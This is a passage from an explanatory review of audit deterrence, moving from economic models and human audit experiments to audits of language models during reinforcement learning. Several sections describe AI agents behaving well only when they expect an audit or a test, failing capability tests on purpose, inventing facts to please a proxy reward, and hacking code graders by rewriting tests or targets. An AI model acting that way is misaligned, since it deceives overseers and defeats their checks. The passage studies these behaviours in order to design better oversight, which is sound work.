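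Her audits still find nothing, because the agent behaves well on every task that she might audit. She therefore can't tell from a clean record whether deterrence is working or the agent can predict her audits. Auditing half the tasks would not solve the problem, since the agent would still recognise a quarter of all tasks as safe. In general, whatever the agent sees before it acts, the chance of an audit given that information must be at least b/(b + L), and an average of 10 per cent across all tasks is not enough.

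According to *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), Gans and Holden's *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026) shows that randomised oversight deters an agent that maximises its own utility only if the agent cannot learn before it acts whether it will face oversight.

### Hiding whether a task is a test

In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) ask how far secrecy can help a principal who can test an AI system and refuse to deploy it, but cannot punish it or restrict what it does. She doesn't know whether the system is aligned, meaning that it shares her goals, or misaligned. If a misaligned system can tell a test from real work, it behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, so the tests are worthless.

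In the model, the principal can make every test look like the real task and erase the system's memory between tasks. The system knows the rules but not whether it is in the first test, the last test or deployment, so it has to choose the same probability of good behaviour each time.

Suppose she gains 10 if a deployed system does the real task well and loses 50 if it does it badly. A misaligned system gains 4 from doing the real task badly, loses 1 from doing it well, and gets 0 if she doesn't deploy it. It gets no direct payoff from the tests. She runs N tests and deploys the system only if it behaves well in all of them.

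A misaligned system that always behaves badly never gets deployed. One that always behaves well gets deployed but then loses 1. If it behaves well with probability p each time, it passes every test with probability pᴺ, and its expected payoff is

pᴺ[4(1 − p) − p] = pᴺ(4 − 5p).

This is highest when

p = (4/5) × N/(N + 1).

The more tests there are, the more likely the system is to behave well in each one. But this probability, p, never reaches 80 per cent, because above that level the system would expect to lose from deployment. With enough tests, it is therefore almost certain to fail at least one. The results below assume that half of all systems are misaligned.

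| Number of tests | Chance that a misaligned system behaves well on each task | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | −0.2 |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 73% | 4% | 4.9 |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 5.0 |

If she deployed systems without testing them, she would lose 20 on average, so without tests she would deploy none. If she could see which systems were aligned, she would deploy only those and average 5. With ten tests she averages close to 5, but with only one she does worse than if she deployed nothing.

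Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. Testing also has a disciplining effect, because a misaligned system that gets through will sometimes do the real task well in case it is a test. The principal breaks even on a system that does the real task badly one time in six. The misaligned system in the example will do it badly more often than that, so she is better off screening it out.

Suppose the misaligned system gains 9 from doing the real task badly. Deployment is then more valuable to it, and it will behave well up to 90 per cent of the time in order to be deployed. The principal can run many tests and deploy any system that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly less than 90 per cent. A misaligned system will behave just well enough to pass, and is worth about 4 to her once deployed. Her average payoff rises to about 7, which is more than she would get by identifying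 and rejecting every misaligned system.

### What survives without commitment

Screening still works when the principal cannot commit to a rule in advance. In the first example, a single bad action proves that the system is misaligned, and she would lose by deploying it. After enough tests with no bad action, she is confident that the system is aligned and wants to deploy it. She therefore has no reason to break her rule in either case.

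Without commitment, the extra gain from discipline disappears. If the misaligned system behaved well 90 per cent of the time, she would want to deploy it even after it failed, so the tests would be no threat and the system would stop behaving well. Instead, it misbehaves one time in six, which makes deploying it worth nothing to her, so she is willing to refuse. As in the inspection game, her indifference determines how often the agent misbehaves. Chen and colleagues' formula shows that she needs 13 tests in this example to reach the payoff of 5, which is the most she can get without commitment.

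The model also shows why erasing memory matters. Suppose the system remembers its earlier tests, and the principal randomises how many there will be. If any number from 0 to 19 is equally likely, the misaligned system that gains 4 will misbehave on its first task, because each time it waits, it risks doing the real task well. It escapes detection only if there are no tests, which happens one time in 20. The principal's average payoff is 3.75.

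But to keep this promise, she must deploy an untested system one time in 20, at an average loss of 20. Without commitment, she would test it first. The last possible task has the same problem, since a misaligned system that reaches it knows the task is real. Chen and colleagues prove that if the system remembers the tests and she cannot commit, she never earns more by testing than by relying on her initial opinion of the system.

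A misaligned system may prefer doing the real task well to not being deployed at all. Chen and colleagues find that the principal can then get it to behave well all the time, with or without commitment and whether or not the system remembers. Such a system is like an agent who would give up shortcuts to keep a valuable job.

Secrecy need not be perfect if the principal can commit. The main condition is that every clue the system might see during deployment also appears often enough in tests. The system must misbehave after at least one of these clues, or it would expect to lose from deployment. With enough tests, the principal will eventually see it misbehave after that clue, but the number of tests may be large. If the clue appears in one test in 100, a system that always and only misbehaves after seeing it passes 10 tests about 90 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent would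 take about 300 tests. Eventual detection is no longer guaranteed if the clue appears only in deployment.

The model assumes that the principal can tell good behaviour from bad in every test. Chen and colleagues point out that this is easier with a mathematical proof than with a long project, which may also be harder to simulate convincingly. A misaligned system may also behave worse if it expects the principal to replace it with another that has similar aims. The threat of refusing deployment is therefore weakest when the job would go to other copies of the same model.

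### Tests that an agent can fail on purpose

A test can also measure what an agent is able to do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model AI agents whose preferences and capabilities are both unknown. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose to seem weak, but a weak agent can't pass it, so passing is hard evidence of ability and failing proves little.

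The principal in this framework commits in advance to rewards and permissions that depend on the agent's report, which can be a statement, a test result or a record of past work. Bergemann and colleagues show that the principal can limit her search to schemes in which the agent reports honestly and then does what she recommends. She still has to deter the agent from combining misreporting with disobedience, for example by hiding an ability during the test and then using it for something she forbade.

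Whether testing helps depends on how ability and alignment are related. In one example, the principal sets the agent's permissions after an evaluation. If more capable agents are also better aligned, she can do as well as if she knew everything about them. She can give wider permissions to agents that pass, because capable agents want those permissions and less capable ones can't get them by bluffing. If more capable agents are worse aligned, she would want to restrict the ones that do well. They would then fail on purpose, so her best policy is to ignore the test and give every agent the same permissions.

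An audit of finished work has the same weakness if its result only leads to tighter limits on capable agents. To learn from good performance, the principal has to let the agent benefit from showing it, and letting the agent benefit is safe only if good performance is also a sign of alignment.

Some of the framework's stronger results depend on unlimited rewards. Bergemann and colleagues show that if several agents hold different beliefs about one another, the principal can get any outcome she wants by rewarding each agent according to how well its report predicts the others'. She could then do without audits. But this result assumes that rewards cost her nothing and have no upper limit, so it does not apply to an agent with limited liability.

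Audits can shape an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not reason about them. Bergemann and colleagues note that if developers retrain or remove models only when they detect misconduct, undetected misconduct persists. Repeated selection of this kind favours models that misbehave only where oversight is weak.

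## Audit experiments with people

In the theory, an agent cheats whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. Economists have tested this on people in the laboratory, where they can change the audit probability and the fine separately. They have also tested it in the field, where they usually can't change the penalty but the people have real jobs and money at stake.

### Fines and audit rates in the laboratory

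Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, had 139 students at the University of Queensland decide in each of 30 periods whether to obey a regulation. Obeying cost a set amount. Students who disobeyed paid a fine if they were inspected and nothing otherwise. Friesen varied the cost, the inspection probability and the fine between periods, and paid each student for one period drawn at random.

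In 13 of the periods, obeying cost 5 Australian dollars. These are the shares of students who obeyed at the two main fines (a dash marks a combination that Friesen did not use):

| Inspection probability | Obeyed, fine of 20 | Obeyed, fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 21% | – |
| 20% | 33% | 19% |
| 30% | 79% | – |
| 40% | – | 49% |
| 60% | – | 81% |

A student who was caught kept the 5 saved by breaking the rule and paid the fine out of other money. If students cared only about their average earnings, they would all start obeying once the inspection probability passed 5 divided by the fine, which is 25 per cent for a fine of 20 and 50 per cent for a fine of 10. With the fine of 20, the biggest increase in obedience came between 20 and 30 per cent, but a third of the students were already obeying at 20 per cent, and a fifth were still breaking the rule at 30 per cent.

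Attitudes to risk explain some of this spread. Before the main task, each student made ten choices between a fairly safe lottery and a riskier one, and 83 per cent disliked risk. Those who made more safe choices obeyed more often.

In the running example, auditing below the required rate was worse than not auditing at all, but this no longer holds if agents vary as much as Friesen's students. Suppose agents respond to audits as the students did to a fine of 20, and each audit costs the principal 6. She gets about 4.4 per task without audits, 5.1 if she audits 10 per cent of tasks, 5.5 at 20 per cent and 7.3 at 30 per cent. Each increase in auditing leaves her better off, although the largest gain still comes from crossing the threshold.

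Friesen mainly tested whether frequent inspections with small fines deter people more or less than rare inspections with large ones. In 16 periods, obeying cost more than the expected fine, so only people who disliked risk had a reason to obey. With an expected fine of 10 and a cost of 11, for example, 72 per cent obeyed under the largest fine. As inspections became more frequent and the fine was reduced to match, the share fell to 45 per cent and then 30 per cent. Six of ten such comparisons showed a significant fall. On average, raising the inspection probability by one percentage point with the expected fine held constant made a student almost one percentage point less likely to obey.

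Becker's model predicts this for people who dislike risk, but the pattern has exceptions. In the table above, a 20 per cent chance of paying 20 and a 40 per cent chance of paying 10 have the same expected cost, yet 33 per cent obeyed in the first case and 49 per cent in the second. When obeying cost less than the expected fine, the mix of probability and fine usually made no difference.

Large fines also did better partly because the alternatives were so small. In one period, students faced an 80 per cent chance of a fine of 5 when obeying cost 5, and only 17 per cent obeyed. A student who broke that rule could never end up worse off than one who obeyed. The experiment gives good reason to avoid fines that barely exceed the gain from cheating, but weaker reason to prefer a very large fine to a large one.

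### When people ignore the audit rate

Friesen's students saw many combinations of fines and probabilities, so they could compare them. Most people who face an audit know at most one audit rate. In *Essays in Behavorial and Experimental Economics*, Laske reports a study with Saccardo and Gneezy that tested whether this difference matters. The subjects were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

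Each participant saw the result of a ten-sided die and reported it to a stranger, who then had to guess the number. If the guess was right, the participant ended up with $15 and the stranger received $15. If it was wrong, the participant ended up with $25 and the stranger received $5. The participant therefore had a reason to lie. An audit of a false report took away either half of the participant's $25 or all of it. (Only one participant in 20, chosen at random, received these larger sums.)

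The formula for the audit probability gives the rate needed to deter lying. Lying gains the participant 10 if the stranger believes the report. A liar who is caught and loses everything ends up 15 worse off than an honest participant, so an audit rate of 10/25, or 40 per cent, should deter lying. If the fine is only half, a caught liar ends up 2.5 worse off, and the required rate rises to 80 per cent. Laske tested rates from 5 to 50 per cent, so someone who cared only about average earnings would be honest in just one case, when the fine was everything and the audit rate was 50 per cent.

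About 1,200 participants faced a single fine and a single audit rate. Another 191 faced a single fine but had to say what they would report at each of the four audit rates. These are the shares who lied:

| Audit rate | One rate, lose half | One rate, lose all | Four rates, lose half | Four rates, lose all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 44% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% | 20% | 38% | 15% |
| 25% | 34% | 23% | 27% | 9% |
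| 50% | 34% | 23% | 18% | 3% |

Without audits, 52 per cent of people lied. People who saw only one audit rate lied much less, and less still when the fine was larger. An audit rate of 5 per cent deterred them as well as one of 50 per cent, even though anyone calculating whether lying paid should have stopped once the rate passed 40 per cent. People who could compare the rates responded strongly to them.

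Laske suggests that people who see a single probability cannot judge whether it is high or low, so they rely on the size of the fine instead. Inattention does not seem to explain the result, because excluding the participants who failed a comprehension check, almost a quarter of the total, made it stronger. Showing people both fines but only one audit rate did not help them use the rate. When the instructions said that some participants would be audited but did not give the rate, people responded to the size of the fine in much the same way.

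Another 929 people played a 20-round version, and those who faced audits learned after each round whether they had been audited. In the first round they again ignored the audit rate. From the second round on, those who could lose half their money lied 30 per cent of the time at an audit rate of 5 per cent and 19 per cent of the time at a rate of 50 per cent. For those who could lose everything, the figures were 16 and 12 per cent.

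Laske expected people who faced a 5 per cent chance of audit each round to lie more once they saw how rarely audits happened, but they did not. Twenty rounds may have been too few for them to learn that the risk was small, since a player is audited only once on average in that time and more than a third of players are never audited.

These responses favour rare audits even over a fairly long run of tasks. In the 20-round version, some people could lose everything. Suppose agents in the running example cut corners as often as those people lied. After the first round, a principal who pays 6 per audit gets about 7.5 per task with no audits, 8.8 if she audits 5 per cent of tasks and 6.6 if she audits half. If she does raise the audit rate, she should tell her agents what it was before, because people notice a change in the rate more easily than the rate itself.

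### Why the laboratory studies disagree

Friesen found that the audit rate matters but the fine matters more, while Laske found that people who see only one audit rate respond only to the fine. But Laske also reviews two studies from the 1980s, by Friedland and by Webley, with samples of 13 and 46 people, in which the audit probability had a more reliable effect than the fine. In a speeding game with 125 participants, DeAngelo and Charness found that a higher chance of punishment deterred more than a higher fine when the expected cost of speeding was high.

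Two larger or more recent studies in the review found that the probability and severity of punishment were interchangeable as deterrents. Khadjavi gave 408 people the chance to steal under combinations of fines and detection rates that had the same expected return, and all of them deterred theft equally well. The other study, by Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair, also found that small and medium fines backfired, possibly because people who face a small fine come to think of it as a price.

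How people respond to fines and the chance of detection also seems to depend on the kind of person. Friesen describes an experiment by Block and Gerety on illegal price-fixing, in which students responded more to larger fines and prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. This fits Becker's exception for people who like risk, although the two groups did not differ in their answers to the experiment's questions about risk. Friesen thinks students are the better guide to regulatory offences and fraud, because many become managers who decide whether a firm complies.

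Studies of ordinary crime generally find that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. But these studies have to estimate the chance of punishment from past records, and cities with more crime may hire more police, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Criminals also face shame and prison, which laboratory experiments leave out.

In the laboratory experiments, audits reduced cheating even at rates too low to deter someone who calculates the expected gain from cheating. A penalty that people could easily picture had a more consistent effect than a change in the audit rate. Participants had no job to lose, so the experiments tested fines rather than dismissal.

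### Employees who report their own results

The field experiment closest to a spot check took place at an American telemarketing company's call centre. Employees asked people to donate to a nonprofit and could claim donations that nobody had promised. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely the firm monitored these claims. The trial involved 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

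The study tested the "rational cheater model", in which employees shirk whenever they gain more than they lose by it. A significant fraction of employees behaved this way, cheating more when the firm monitored them less. A substantial proportion did not respond to the change in monitoring. Employees' opinions of how well the firm treated them explained part of this difference.

Audits are worth less when many agents would be honest anyway. Suppose half the agents in the running example never cut corners. Without audits, the error rate is 5 per cent instead of 10, and the principal gets 7 per task. Auditing a tenth of the tasks still brings her 9.4, but her gain from doing so falls from 5.4 to 2.4. Unless she can tell the two groups apart, she must still audit 10 per cent of tasks, because each dishonest agent weighs its own gain against its own risk.

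A large honest group also makes the audit threat less believable. In the inspection game, where an audit cost 3, the principal was willing to audit only if agents cut corners at least 60 per cent of the time. If half the agents never cut corners, the overall rate cannot exceed 50 per cent. A principal who cannot commit to audits then stops auditing, and the dishonest half cut corners whenever they can.

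MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the study warns that monitoring may also alienate honest employees. If closer checks made some of them feel distrusted and stop caring about the work, auditing would be even less beneficial. The experiment varied the monitoring but not the penalty, so it shows that deterrence works on some employees, but not how much of the effect comes from fear of dismissal.

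### Certain audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java that were each about to build a road with public money. A typical project cost about $8,900. An elected village team bought the sand, rock and gravel and hired the workers. Its members could steal by inflating receipts or charging the project for labour that villagers had donated.

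The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, the villagers learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The agency then confirmed this by letter and audited one village in each of these subdistricts during construction to show that the threat was real. It audited all 283 villages after the roads were finished.

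To estimate how much money had gone missing, Olken sent engineers to every village. They dug ten small holes at random places in each road to measure the materials, and asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and gravel is always lost in honest construction, so Olken's team also built four short test roads to find the normal loss. Olken counted the gap between each village's accounts and the engineers' estimate as missing spending. The gap averaged about 24 per cent.

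The certainty of being audited reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent to just under 20 per cent, or about $700 on a typical project. Olken's working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, concludes that this saving more than justified the cost of the audits.

This saving came almost entirely from deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the saving cannot come from money that those audits recovered. Villagers did not know the engineers were coming, so they could not prepare. About a quarter of the villages in the audit group had already had their first audit during construction, and the findings may have led to some corrections.

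A surprising amount of money was still missing when an audit was certain. Olken points out that the auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely found evidence that would prove theft. The audit rate was 100 per cent, but the detection rate was low. Suppose an audit has a one in ten chance of exposing a theft that would bring an official 100. Even if the audit is certain, the official must stand to lose 900 before the theft stops being worthwhile. More frequent audits were impossible, so only better evidence or heavier penalties could have reduced the theft further.

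The penalties were mostly social. Auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting, and officials who had stolen usually had to return the money in public. Prosecution was possible but rare. The village might also lose future projects under the same programme. Threatening to dismiss team members could add little to these penalties, because they earned only about $51 each from the entire project.

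Officials also seem to have shifted to benefits that auditors were less likely to count as theft. In villages that expected an audit, more of the project jobs went to relatives of project officials. A principal who measures only the audited kind of misconduct will overestimate how much the audits improved behaviour.

### People who already know the truth

Villagers can sometimes check a project more cheaply than an auditor can, but in Olken's experiment, neither of two measures to involve them had a significant effect on missing spending, on average. In some villages, he sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. In others, he sent an anonymous comment form with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and each village that received forms returned hundreds of comments.

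The invitations reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials. Workers know what they were paid, and each has a personal reason to complain if cheated. A thin layer of gravel harms each villager only a little, so each can leave the complaining to someone else. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise direct the forms to their supporters.

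Tax authorities use the same principle on a much larger scale. Employers report what they paid each worker, and banks report the interest they paid each customer, so the authority can check a taxpayer's return against these figures at almost no cost. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) used a Danish experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers to measure how much this reporting matters. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers warning them that an audit was possible or certain.

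Evasion was close to zero on income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of their self-reported income the following year. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, because there was almost nothing left to correct.

A warning letter can only deter, since no audit has happened when the taxpayer files the return. An earlier audit catches unpaid tax, and it may also change how likely the taxpayer thinks another audit is. The authority has no relationship to terminate in either case. The taxpayer has to pay what is owed and perhaps a penalty.

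Third-party reports help explain why taxpayers comply more than the low American audit rates in the earlier section would suggest. For most wages, the chance of detecting a false return is far higher than the audit rate, because a computer compares every return with the employer's report. A principal with independent records of an agent's work can likewise compare the agent's claims with those records automatically and save her audits for claims that no record covers. This check fails if the agent controls the records, or if the third party supplying them gains by agreeing with the agent.

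### Auditing the auditors

A third party that depends on the agent for money may be worse than none, because its reports look like independent evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer, so the value of future business encouraged false reports instead of deterring them.

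*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a reform on 473 plants. For a random group of plants, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, independent technicians repeated the measurements at a sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

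Under the ordinary system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. Under the reform, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

The repeat measurements served the same purpose as audits in other settings. Checking an auditor's reading costs less than supervising a plant all year, and it can deter every auditor who thinks a check might follow. But the reform changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Repeat measurements alone might have achieved much less if the plants could still have chosen their auditors.

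The effect on the plants also depended on Gujarat's state regulator using the accurate reports, because the auditors could not punish anyone themselves. The regulator had power over the plants, including the right to close them. It had held this right all along, but false reports had made it hard to use.

### Mayors who can lose their office

Voters can dismiss a mayor, but they may not know how the mayor spent public money. Brazil tried to inform them by auditing the use of federal funds in municipalities chosen by lottery and publishing the results. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) uses the lottery to compare municipalities that had already been audited with similar ones that had not.

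An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action against corruption about 20 per cent more likely. The 8 per cent is a proportion of existing corruption, so it is a smaller effect than Olken's reduction of eight percentage points, which was more than a quarter of the missing money.

Losing office seems to have been the less important threat. Avis, Ferraz and Finan fitted a model of voters and mayors to the data and attributed most of the reduction to risks other than losing an election, such as prosecution. A mayor in their last permitted term has no re-election at stake, just as the borrower on the last loan has no further loan at stake, but the mayor still faces legal penalties.

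The comparison probably understates what the programme achieved. Municipalities that had never been audited could still be drawn in the next lottery, so their mayors already had a reason to behave. The 8 per cent measures only the additional effect of an actual audit.

### Rare audits and very large penalties

The trials provide little evidence about the very rare audits and very large penalties that are cheapest in Becker's model. The lowest audit rate among the audited groups in Laske's experiment was 5 per cent, and the most anyone could lose was $25 that they had been promised in the experiment. Olken compared an audit rate of 4 per cent with one of 100 per cent, so the result does not show whether a rate of 20 per cent would have achieved most of the saving.

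Experimenters cannot easily fill this gap because they would have to take large sums from people who were caught, including people whom a faulty audit had wrongly accused. Hypothetical penalties reveal little about how people behave when their careers are at stake. Firms do dismiss people for false reports, but none of the trials varied the value of the job an employee stood to lose. The prediction that a better job allows fewer audits therefore remains largely untested here.

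People also need a long time to gain experience with rare audits. At an audit rate of 1 per cent, a person would wait 100 tasks on average for the first audit, five times the length of Laske's repeated game. Someone who has completed several hundred tasks without an audit may come to treat the risk as zero, even if the penalty is enormous.

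## Experiments that audit language models during training

The people in these trials had to estimate how likely an audit was, and many did so badly. An audit during training can change a language model directly, so the model does not have to estimate this likelihood.

### A lower reward as the penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same prompt and a program gives each one a score, called its reward. An update to the model's weights then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If the developer audits a response, finds it bad and lowers its reward, the update makes the model less likely to write responses like it. This doesn't require the model to fear audits or know that they exist. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentivized" to mean that training makes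 a behaviour more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

The formula for the audit rate, b/(b + L), also applies to training. Here b is how much more reward a shortcut earns than honest work if nobody audits it, and L is how much less it earns than honest work if an audit exposes it. Above that rate, the average update discourages the shortcut.

The threat of an audit can deter a person who has never cheated, but a training update can discourage only shortcuts that the model took and an audit caught. The model therefore has to do some bad work before training can deter it. The effect then lasts after the audits stop, at least until further training changes it. An update also avoids the problem of dismissing a model and replacing it with an identical copy, since every later copy includes the change.

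### How models exploit a cheap score

Developers usually train on a proxy reward, a score that is easy enough to compute for every response. It often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on pairs of responses to predict which is better. A gold reward is harder to obtain, but the developer trusts it more. If the proxy overrates some style of writing, responses in that style get above-average rewards and become more common, even if they are no better.

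Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, very small by current standards. Their proxies agreed with the gold reward, the average of two larger reward models, on about 80 per cent of response pairs. They put both rewards on the same scale and call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent". After 600 updates, the gold reward had risen only 34 to 59 per cent as much as the proxy reward, and the rest of the proxy reward's gain was rent. In the run they describe most closely, the gold reward stopped rising after about 370 updates while the proxy reward kept rising.

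The models learned different behaviours from the two proxies. One proxy, built on a Qwen model, gave high scores to confident details. Models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 to 95 per cent before reinforcement learning. The other proxy, built on a Llama model, gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent. Models trained on it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. They left 67 and 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

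Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, but such answers did not become more common during training. Neither proxy scored them higher than correct answers, so the updates did not favour them. A developer deciding what to audit should therefore look for mistakes that the proxy rewards, as well as those it fails to penalise.

### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

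Wang and colleagues then added audits to one of their pairings, a Qwen model trained on the Qwen proxy. An unaudited response received its proxy reward. An audited response received

gold reward − F × (rent above a tolerance),

where F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance was high enough to exempt 90 per cent of the responses the model wrote before reinforcement learning. Random audits covered 2, 5 or 20 per cent of responses, with F at 50, 20 or 5, so the audit probability times F was always 1. Becker's model predicts that all three should deter equally.

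Because the audits feed gold reward into training, Wang and colleagues used two other models to judge the results. The win rate below is the share of 300 prompts on which these judges preferred the final model's response to the one it gave before reinforcement learning. Most figures are averages of three runs.

| Audits | Responses audited | F | Win rate | Share of proxy gain that was rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
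| None | 0% | – | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit probability (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare, severe audits halved the share of rent but hardly improved the responses. Nearly all of the rise in the win rate came between audit probabilities of 2 and 5 per cent, so the results support avoiding very rare audits more strongly than they support making moderately rare ones more frequent.

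Friesen's students responded the other way, obeying more when fines were large and inspections rare. Most of them disliked risk and knew the size of the fine in advance. The model learned only from fines it had received, and these were rare at an audit rate of 2 per cent. Of the 512 responses in each update, about 10 would be audited, and at the start of training only about one of those 10 would have enough rent to be fined.

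A large fine also distorts the update it appears in. Suppose a model writes eight equally bad responses to a prompt, each with a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1. Each response then has rent of 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.5. If F is 50 and the developer audits one response, its reward falls to 0.5 − 25 = −24.5. The training method compares each response with the average of the other seven, so the fined response is 26.5 below its average and the others are each about 3.8 above theirs. The update therefore makes the seven unaudited responses more likely, although they are just as bad as the fined one. With F at 5, the fined response is only 4 below its average and the others are about 0.6 above theirs.

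Over many updates these errors average out, because each of the eight is equally likely to be the one audited. But training has a limited number of updates, and a few extreme rewards can dominate the updates they appear in. For a response that exceeds the tolerance by 1, the average fine is 1 at every audit rate p, but the variance is (1 − p)/p, which is 49 at an audit rate of 2 per cent and 4 at 20 per cent. Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in training, where the lowest score relative to the comparison group was −28.7 at 2 per cent and −7.5 at 20 per cent.

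However, the comparison is not quite a test of Becker's prediction, because more frequent audits raise the average loss even when the average fine is the same. An audited response loses its rent in addition to the fine, because the gold reward replaces the proxy reward. In the example, the average loss is 0.53 at an audit rate of 2 per cent and 0.80 at 20 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate deterrence from the effect of replacing the reward by auditing 5 per cent of responses without a fine. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points when they added the fine, so they attribute most of the benefit to deterrence. That is reasonable at 5 per cent but less certain at 20 per cent, where they did not test audits without a fine. If the effect of replacing the reward grew in proportion to the audit rate, it would add 5.6 points at 20 per cent, more than the whole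 gain of 4.8. It probably grows more slowly, since giving every response its gold reward added only 9.1 points.

### Targeted audits and bunching below the threshold

Random audits waste money on responses that nobody has reason to doubt. For their targeted audits, Wang and colleagues scored each response with both proxies and audited it if the Qwen proxy's score exceeded the Llama proxy's by more than a fixed threshold. The idea is that a large disagreement suggests one proxy is overrating the response.

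Per thousand audits, targeting raised the win rate by 0.26 points and random audits at 5 per cent raised it by 0.28. Targeting had the highest win rate of any partial audit, slightly above random audits at 20 per cent, which used 2.4 times as many audits. But its lead over random audits at 5 per cent was 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.0 to 5.3. Targeting also used more audits than planned, because the two proxies disagreed more often as training changed the model. The threshold would have selected 5 per cent of responses before reinforcement learning, but the share audited rose to 8.2 per cent.

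The gold reward was the same with targeted audits as with none, so it does not support even this small lead. The case for targeting here therefore depends on the two judges.

A fixed threshold can also teach a model to stay just below it. Economists call this bunching and look for it in tax data, where taxpayers may report incomes just below the level where a higher rate or stricter enforcement begins. A model can do the same without knowing the rule, because training updates discourage responses above the threshold that are fined but not similar responses just below it.

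Wang and colleagues tested for bunching by counting responses at each level of disagreement and fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out a narrow band just below the threshold. That band contained 3.7 per cent more responses than the curve predicted, compared with 0.1 per cent more under random audits, which have no threshold. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has a confidence interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so it may be due to chance. Even if it is real, the model was not escaping audits on a large scale, because the share of responses audited went up.

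The audit results come from one small model, one proxy and one level of average fine. A larger model might learn to avoid a targeted rule more thoroughly, but the results don't show how much more.

### Auditing where cheating pays most

Targeting worked much better in a second set of experiments. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming tasks scored by a simple test, with a stricter check as the audit. A "hack" is a response that passes the simple test without solving the problem. In one environment, which used problems from the website LeetCode, the model could supply its own test function, which the grader ran. In the other, called Countdown-Code, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target number, but it could change the target in its own file.

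Li and colleagues started from models that already hacked about a quarter of the time, trained them for another 40 steps, and audited only responses that had passed the simple test. They had to decide what reward to give a caught hack and which responses to audit.

Giving a caught hack the same reward as an ordinary failure may teach the model nothing. On the LeetCode tasks, a pass earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5. Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem, of which 4 are hacks that pass and 12 are honest failures. The average reward is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and each failure 0.75 below. If an audit catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every response has the same reward and the update does nothing. If it gives them −2.5 instead, each hack is 2.25 below the new average and each failure 0.75 above, so the update discourages hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged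 them without the audit. Li and colleagues call −2.5 the reflected penalty, because it is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it.

To decide which responses to audit, they grouped the responses by prompt and counted how many in each group had passed. They audited the groups with the fewest passes first and continued until they had used up the budget. A hack stands out most when nearly everything else in its group fails, so the update favours it most strongly there. Li and colleagues' training method divides each response's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of K responses in which k pass and the others all fail, a pass that nobody audits then has a score of

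√[(K − 1)(K − k)/(K·k)].

With 16 responses, this is 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if twelve pass. Catching a hack is therefore worth more than six times as much when only one response passes as when twelve do.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this order is best. Let v(k) be the average amount by which one audit in a group with k passes lowers the total score of all the hacks in a batch. If v(k) is never negative and never rises with k, auditing the low-pass groups first gives the lowest expected total of any rule that audits whole groups, selects them only by the number of passes, and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof resembles the solution to a knapsack problem. Each audit lowers the total by v(k) on average, so the developer should use the limited audit budget where v(k) is highest, which is in the groups with the fewest passes.

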